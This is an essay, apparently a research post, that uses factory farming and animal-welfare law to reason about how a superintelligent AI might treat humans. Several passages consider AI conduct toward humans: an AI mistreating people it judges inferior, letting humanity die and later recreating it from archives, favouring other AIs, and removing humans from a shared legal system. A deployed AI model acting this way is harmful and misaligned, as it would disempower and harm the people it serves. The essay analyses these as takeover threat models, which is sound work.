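People seem to underrate cows' minds when they are about to eat beef. An AI that ranked beings by capacity wouldn't need to underrate human minds to justify mistreating people, because it could judge those minds accurately and still find them far below its own.

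### An AI would learn from human writing

The last common ancestor of humans and chickens lived more than 300 million years ago. A language model learns most of its concepts from things that people wrote, so in some ways it may be closer to humans than humans are to chickens.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this could give an AI at least a little concern for humans. By comparison, it says, people probably wouldn't want an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out or suffer if protecting it was completely safe and took almost no resources. This is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, and the fact that people eat real octopuses may count against it.

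One reader of the essay pointed to humans' treatment of indigenous peoples and extinct species, and asked why an AI trained on human data would do better. Another replied that people do make some effort to save endangered species. Both are right about the past, since people have protected some weaker beings and destroyed others.

An AI might also care about humanity but not about the people now alive. A reply in the same discussion describes a hypothetical, very stingy AI that lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. An AI that valued humans only in the abstract might consider this a success.

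Human writing favours humans over animals, but an AI could learn from it either that humans matter most or that one's own kind matters most. Many participants in Caviola's research believed the latter. Both lessons fit nearly all of this writing because the writers were human, but the second would lead an AI to favour other AIs.

### An AI might see more clearly

Shoppers forget about hens, misjudge how they live, and feel no more for a million of them than for one. A superintelligent AI might have none of these limits. It could keep track of every human and know how each was doing, unless its training had given it a reason not to.

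If an AI understood human welfare more accurately, humans would be safer, but perhaps not by much. A shopper who values each unit of a hen's welfare at 20 cents, and thinks better housing adds five units, will pay $1 extra for eggs from better-housed hens. If she learns that the housing really adds ten units, she will pay $2 extra. She will now buy the eggs if they cost $1.50 more, but still not if they cost $5 more. The correction changes her estimate of the benefit to the hen, but not how much she cares about it.

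Valuing animals in proportion to their number wouldn't necessarily help either. The median bidder in Lusk and Norwood's auction offered about a tenth of what it costs to keep one hen out of a cage for a year. If she had valued 1,000 hens a thousand times as much, she would still have offered only about a tenth of the cost, because the cost would also be a thousand times higher.

A more intelligent AI might also care more about humans, but there is little reason to count on it. Van Belle is confident that beings more sentient than humans would draw finer moral distinctions, such as judging individuals separately from humanity as a whole. He has little confidence that they would be more moral, and notes that power can corrupt.

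### Farmed animals are not the only animals

People also keep pets and protect wildlife, so a critic can say that the analogy selects the animals people treat worst. Farmed animals are not a rare exception, since they far outnumber pets. But a forecast of how an AI would treat humans should depend on which animals humans would most resemble, not on which are most numerous.

Humans' situation would have little in common with that of farmed animals, because an AI would have little use for what humans produce. They might be more like pets, comfortable but not in control of their lives, if the AI enjoyed their company or its developers had trained it to look after them.

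Wildlife is probably the closest match. Wild animals mostly live on land that people could use for something else, and people protect some of them without getting much in return. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says that the species now at risk of extinction are those that are costly to preserve. People may not notice the harm they do, may fail to coordinate, or may not want to tolerate the damage an animal does.

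A superintelligent AI would surely notice what was happening to humans. Competing AIs would find it harder to coordinate, and humans could do more damage than any wild animal. Humans would therefore be safest under a single AI that was at least slightly kind and too powerful to fear them.

### What the differences do to each reading

Two of the differences defeat the strong reading, at least as a forecast drawn directly from factory farms. Humans would have little to offer a superintelligent AI, and farmed animals are the wrong animals to compare humans with. Someone could still predict that an AI with some empathy would treat humans badly, but they would have to argue from what happened to displaced horses and wildlife, and from the chance that AIs will compete for resources.

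Neither difference affects the weak reading, which is only that having some empathy isn't enough to protect the weaker party. Factory farming supports this as a counterexample, and a counterexample doesn't have to be typical. To avoid the conclusion, someone would have to show that AIs are a special case in which empathy reliably protects the weaker party. Being well informed wouldn't make them one, since some well-informed and sympathetic people still buy factory-farmed meat. Training might, if developers could reliably make an AI give human welfare enough weight, but the protection would then come from that weight rather than from merely having some empathy.

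The other three differences could help or harm humans, depending on the AI. Speech would help people explain what they want to an AI that cared, but it also lets them organize, which might make them seem dangerous to it. An AI that saw personhood as a threshold humans meet would have reason to protect them, but one that saw it as a matter of degree could justify sacrificing them. An AI could also learn from human writing to put either humans or its own kind first.

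## What has improved the treatment of animals

Some farmed animals live better than they would have thirty years ago. The European Union has banned bare battery cages since 2012, several American states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, and many food companies have promised to stop buying such eggs. People felt sorry for animals long before these changes, so empathy can't explain them by itself.

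### What voters accepted and what they refused

In four recent votes, the public decided directly on rules for farmed animals.

| Vote | In favour | What the measure required |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Question 3 (2016) | 77.6% | No sale of eggs, veal or pork from tightly confined animals |
| California, Proposition 12 (2018) | 62.7% | Similar, with minimum space for each animal and no cages for hens |
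| Switzerland, factory farming initiative (2022) | 37.1% | Organic standards or better for all farm animals, including those behind imported food |
| Denver, slaughterhouse ban (2024) | about 36% | Closure of slaughterhouses in the city |

These results could mean that voters accept small costs for animals' sake but refuse large ones. The first three votes fit this reading well. Massachusetts supporters described cage-free eggs as "the right thing to do at the right cost" in an official argument reproduced by the Animal Law Conference (2018). Arizona's agriculture department later estimated that a similar rule for hens would raise wholesale prices by up to 39 cents a dozen, or less than $8.80 a year for someone who eats an average number of eggs, according to KJZZ's *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers* (2026).

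The Swiss proposal would have cost much more. It would have required every farm to meet at least the 2018 rules of Bio Suisse, an organic label, according to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*. Opponents quoted in Food Ingredients First's *Swiss reject ban on factory farming to avert price crisis* (2022) predicted that animal products would become 20–40% more expensive. If they were right, a household spending 300 francs a month on meat, milk and eggs would have paid 60 to 120 francs more. Supporters replied that the initiative would not affect 95% of farms, according to the voter-information service easyvote.

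Cost wasn't the only issue. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), a survey of 3,112 people after the vote, headed its discussion of the initiative with the view that existing law protects farm animals well enough. Someone who believed that would have voted no even if the change had been free.

An earlier Swiss vote more clearly suggests that people who care about animals may still reject protections that require sacrifices from humans. In February 2022, voters rejected an unconditional ban on experiments on animals and humans, which would also have banned imports of products developed that way. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Februar 2022* (2022) found no majority for the ban even among people who strongly trusted animal protection organisations. Those voters presumably cared about animals, but the ban would have affected medicines.

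Denver's vote is the hardest to explain by what the measure would have cost voters. The ban would have closed one lamb plant with about 160 workers, and shops could have bought lamb from elsewhere, so most voters would hardly have noticed a change in price. But the workers would have lost their jobs, and their neighbours were among the voters. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the producers who would have to change were mostly in other states. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 3, Minimum Size Requirements for Farm Animal Containment (2016)* quotes the head of the state's farm bureau, who opposed the measure, as saying that the banned practices largely didn't exist there.

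Voters may therefore be most willing to protect animals when the cost to themselves is small and strangers bear the larger losses, but four votes are too few to establish this. California's result is also hard to interpret. The official argument against Proposition 12 came from animal advocates who thought it too weak, so the state's voter guide gave voters little reason to worry about prices.

### Why cruelty laws leave out ordinary farming

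In most American states, someone who keeps a dog in a crate too small for it to turn around could face prosecution, but a farmer who keeps a pregnant sow that way usually couldn't unless the state has a law about sows.

General cruelty laws typically forbid causing animals unnecessary suffering. Legislators wrote them with individual acts in mind, such as a driver beating a horse. Read literally, they might also forbid routine procedures like cutting off piglets' tails without pain relief. Many states therefore exempt customary farming practices.

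The practical argument for doing this is that some painful procedures prevent worse injuries, and a judge may know too little about farming to tell which ones. Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026) reports a similar argument against Proposition 12 from the American Veterinary Medical Association, which complains that it "restricts veterinarians' flexibility" to care for animals according to their needs. There is also a political reason. Animals can't vote, while farmers are well organised and know exactly what a stricter law would take from them.

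Whatever the reason for it, the exemption makes a practice lawful because it is common, so the industry in effect sets its own legal standard. Once price competition has pushed most producers into using cages, cages count as customary and the cruelty law no longer applies to them.

Federal law covers transport and slaughter but sets no welfare standards for animals on farms. Its slaughter rules also exclude poultry. Protection therefore depends on laws that restrict particular practices. Question 3, for example, defined a hen as confined if she had less than 1.5 square feet of floor space or could not spread both wings without touching anything. It also exempted pork in sandwiches, pizzas and hot dogs.

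Even a detailed law can change without the animals having a say. In 2021 the Massachusetts legislature let some housing systems give each hen only one square foot of space, while adding requirements for perches, nest boxes and places to dust-bathe. Several animal groups welcomed the trade-off, but another called it a betrayal. Both sides could argue for what they thought hens would prefer.

### How far company promises have gone

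A large company's promise to buy only cage-free eggs partly has the effect of a law, because producers who give up cages won't lose that customer to rivals selling cheaper eggs from caged hens. Campaign groups won many of these promises by threatening companies with bad publicity, which managers can want to avoid even if they feel nothing for hens.

Compassion in World Farming, one of these groups, tracks the results in its EggTrack report. The report's latest figure for the global average transition to cage-free eggs is 79%, up from 64% in an earlier edition, according to Food Ingredients First's *EU Livestock Strategy revives cage-free farming push as Brussels targets protein security*. Many companies had set a deadline of the end of 2025, so a fair amount of the promised change is late.

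An average of 79% could mean that four fifths of the companies had kept their promises and the others hadn't started, or that every company was about four fifths of the way there. If companies that have made little progress tend not to report it, the true figure is lower. But even partly kept, these promises have moved far more hens out of cages than shoppers choosing between cartons would have.

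### Where the laws stand in late 2026

About 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition called "End the Cage Age". In 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, promised legislation by the end of 2023, but it missed the deadline. Campaigners took the Commission to the EU's court, with a hearing set for March 2026. Crónica's *Igualdad Animal. Comisión Europea* (2026) describes the case as the first to seek to hold the Commission legally accountable for failing to act on such a citizens' petition.

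In July 2026 the Commission again promised a proposal, this time for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* describes a leaked draft, which the Commission planned to present on 9 December. Farms with existing cages would have 12 years to convert, so if the law took effect in 2028, some hens would remain in cages until 2040. About 135 million EU hens, 34.5% of the total, were still in cages in 2025. Their cages are larger than the old battery cages and have a nest and a perch, but G4Food's *Eliminarea cuștilor pentru găini* puts the minimum usable space at 600 square centimetres per hen, a little less than a sheet of A4 paper. A proposal for pigs should follow in 2027.

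The draft estimates that the changes would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, or 90 cents a year for someone who eats 300. That includes ending the routine killing of about 330 million male chicks a year. Such a small cost to consumers can't explain years of delay, but the farms that own the cages would have to replace them and have much more at stake than any egg buyer.

In the United States, state laws have survived most challenges so far. The Supreme Court upheld California's Proposition 12 in 2023 (Capital Press, *Trump lawsuit narrows attack on California egg rules*, 2025). The federal government then sued California on different grounds, arguing that a 1970 egg inspection law barred states from setting their own standards. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the government hadn't shown that it had been harmed. By October the challenge had resumed,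 and the court refused to dismiss it but let California appeal immediately (Atkins, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*, 2026). A similar federal suit against Michigan failed the same month.

In November 2026, a state judge struck down Arizona's cage-free rule, holding that the agriculture department could not impose such a ban without clearer permission from the legislature. The judge accepted that an estimated $3,380 in extra egg costs gave the plaintiff, who owned three restaurants, the right to sue. A hen has no comparable right to sue over being caged, so she depends on people to do it for her. Massachusetts's Question 3 originally gave that power only to the attorney general.

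Congress could do more damage to these laws than the courts have. The House passed a farm bill in April 2026 that would stop states from enforcing certain standards on livestock products from elsewhere. The Senate agriculture committee left that provision out of its version. The two chambers had not yet agreed on a bill at the end of November, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026).

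Some farmers now defend the state laws. In Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026), the head of the state's poultry association says its members were "very happy" with the dismissal. They had spent millions of dollars converting their barns and didn't want cheaper caged eggs back in the shops. A Missouri hog farmer who earns about 5% more for pigs sold in California opposes the House provision for a similar reason. A binding rule can therefore give members of the stronger party a selfish reason to keep it. People who cared about hens had to campaign for the rule first, but the farmers who now benefit from it needn't share that concern.

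### Whether wealth and reflection enlarge concern

Richer countries tend to have stricter animal welfare laws, but they also eat more meat. People in rich countries eat several times as much meat per person as people in the poorest, and consumption in China rose steeply as incomes grew. This gives mixed support to some people's hope that animals will be safer as societies grow richer and think harder about ethics, and that a rich, thoughtful AI would treat humans well for the same reason.

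Switzerland is among the world's richest countries, and its government considers its animal protection law one of the strictest anywhere. But Schweizer Bauer's *Wie wird die Massentierhaltungs-Initiative abschneiden?* (2022) reports that the number of chickens there doubled between 1985 and 2021, from 6.2 to about 12.6 million, while the numbers of cattle and pigs fell slightly. The human population grew by about a third over the same period.

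If a strict law reduced each chicken's suffering by a third while the number of chickens doubled, total suffering would rise by a third. Wealth can make people willing to pay more for each animal's welfare, but it also lets them buy more meat, so more animals can still end up suffering.

Lewis Bollard, who has led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals, doubts that more wealth would solve the problem. He argues in Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?* that people could already afford to end factory farming several times over and choose not to. The figures for meat chickens support him, since giving all of them better lives would take roughly a thousandth of world output. He adds that the meat industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, which raised output, but mostly avoided technologies that mainly help animals. One of these identifies male chicks inside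 the egg, so that hatcheries don't have to kill them after they hatch. It is the main alternative available to hatcheries, which the leaked EU draft would require to stop killing the chicks.

The evidence is mixed on whether reflection makes people more supportive of protecting animals. A little over a month before the Swiss vote on factory farming, polls looked favourable, according to the referendum database Swissvotes, but 62.9% voted no. Weeks of public argument seem to have reduced support, much as support for an American slaughterhouse ban fell when researchers asked people to consider the consequences. But a campaign differs from calm reflection because it includes interested parties on both sides, and voters may have learned about costs without thinking more deeply about animals.

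Public opinion may shift toward protecting animals over decades. In 1988 Massachusetts voters defeated a measure that would have given a state official broad power to regulate the treatment of farm animals. In 2016 more than three quarters of the state's voters approved Question 3, which listed three kinds of animal and what each should be able to do. Some change in opinion seems likely, but the votes can't show how much because the measures differed.

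Bollard is also unsure that AI would improve human morals. He thinks current systems mostly reflect people's inconsistent views back at them, whereas optimists imagine rational machines that would persuade people to extend to all animals the concern they already have for some.

### Meat without the animal

A more hopeful view is that people have only ever wanted the meat, not the suffering. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that factory farming is unlikely to last into the far future, because an animal's brain uses energy and contributes nothing to the taste. The essay says it would be surprising if the best design for a chair had to be able to suffer, and only slightly less surprising if the best way to make meat did. Once people can have delicious meat without suffering, they should have no reason to keep factory farms.

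This is consistent with Bollard's view that people won't pay to end the suffering, because the essay predicts that eventually they won't have to. He too sees alternatives to meat as the main way advanced AI could help animals. If a substitute were as good as chicken and no more expensive, even very slight concern for animals would be enough to make someone switch.

Price may not be the only obstacle, though. Cage-free eggs are a close substitute for conventional ones, yet the survey of American egg buyers implied that conventional eggs would still have about a third of the market if both cost the same. Some of those buyers may distrust the label or have answered carelessly, but others may not care about hens at all. A new kind of meat would also have to overcome disgust and attachment to familiar food.

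Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, is the closest thing to what the essay describes. Singapore was the first country to allow its sale, in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023. By the end of 2025, companies had sold only small quantities, mostly through restaurants, and had not matched the price of ordinary chicken. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and several other states later did the same. The essay suggests that an early ban on new foods could become permanent.

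If cheap cultivated meat ended factory farming, concern for animals might have contributed little, because shoppers who don't care about chickens would also buy the cheaper product.

### Law instead of shared values

Farms that stopped caging hens have usually done so because a rule or contract required it. Humans facing a powerful AI might therefore do better to rely on rules than on its feelings. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for something similar since 2009. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would want good prices, people they liked and safety from theft and violence, and would care much less about how the locals answered surveys about their values.

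He thinks the same applies to AIs of any kind, which he calls "robots". While AIs are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Later, humans would be like retirees with few skills to sell. They could live comfortably on their savings if the AIs respected their property, and even a modest income would buy a lot in a very rich economy.

AIs would have a reason to respect humans' property if they used the same law among themselves, because an AI that helped to seize human property would weaken the rules that protected its own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that large societies prevent war and theft mostly through commitments and monitoring, and rely little on empathy with distant strangers. He recommends that humans and AIs live among each other, with as few formal legal distinctions between them as possible.

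Rules are also easier to check than values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares AIs to companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a firm gave its workers their toilet breaks, but could hardly tell whether its policy on breaks was the best one by some shared set of values. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging the policies of an AI more intelligent than they are. Similarly, it is easier to check whether a farmer obeys the law on cages than whether he treats his hens kindly, because anyone can measure a cage.

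Animals have never had to enforce the laws that protect them. Those laws restrain some people because other people want them to, and human officials and courts apply them. Humans living under much stronger AIs might have to make those AIs obey. The reply to Hanson accepts that rules matter most if humanity "still has a say", and that values may matter most if the first powerful AI leaves nobody else any influence. A reader of Hanson's original post argued that such laws must include effective ways to prevent centralised power, and suggested that many competing AIs might keep one another in check.

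Competing AIs could enforce a law among themselves without extending it to humans, as people have done with animals. Human law protects property and contracts between people fairly well, but it counts hens as property and exempts ordinary farming from the rules against cruelty. Hanson's proposal depends on humans having the same rights as the AIs in a shared legal system, a position animals have never had in human law. If AIs could remove humans from the system without making their own rights less secure, they would lose their selfish reason to protect human property, and humans would again depend on how much the AIs cared about them.
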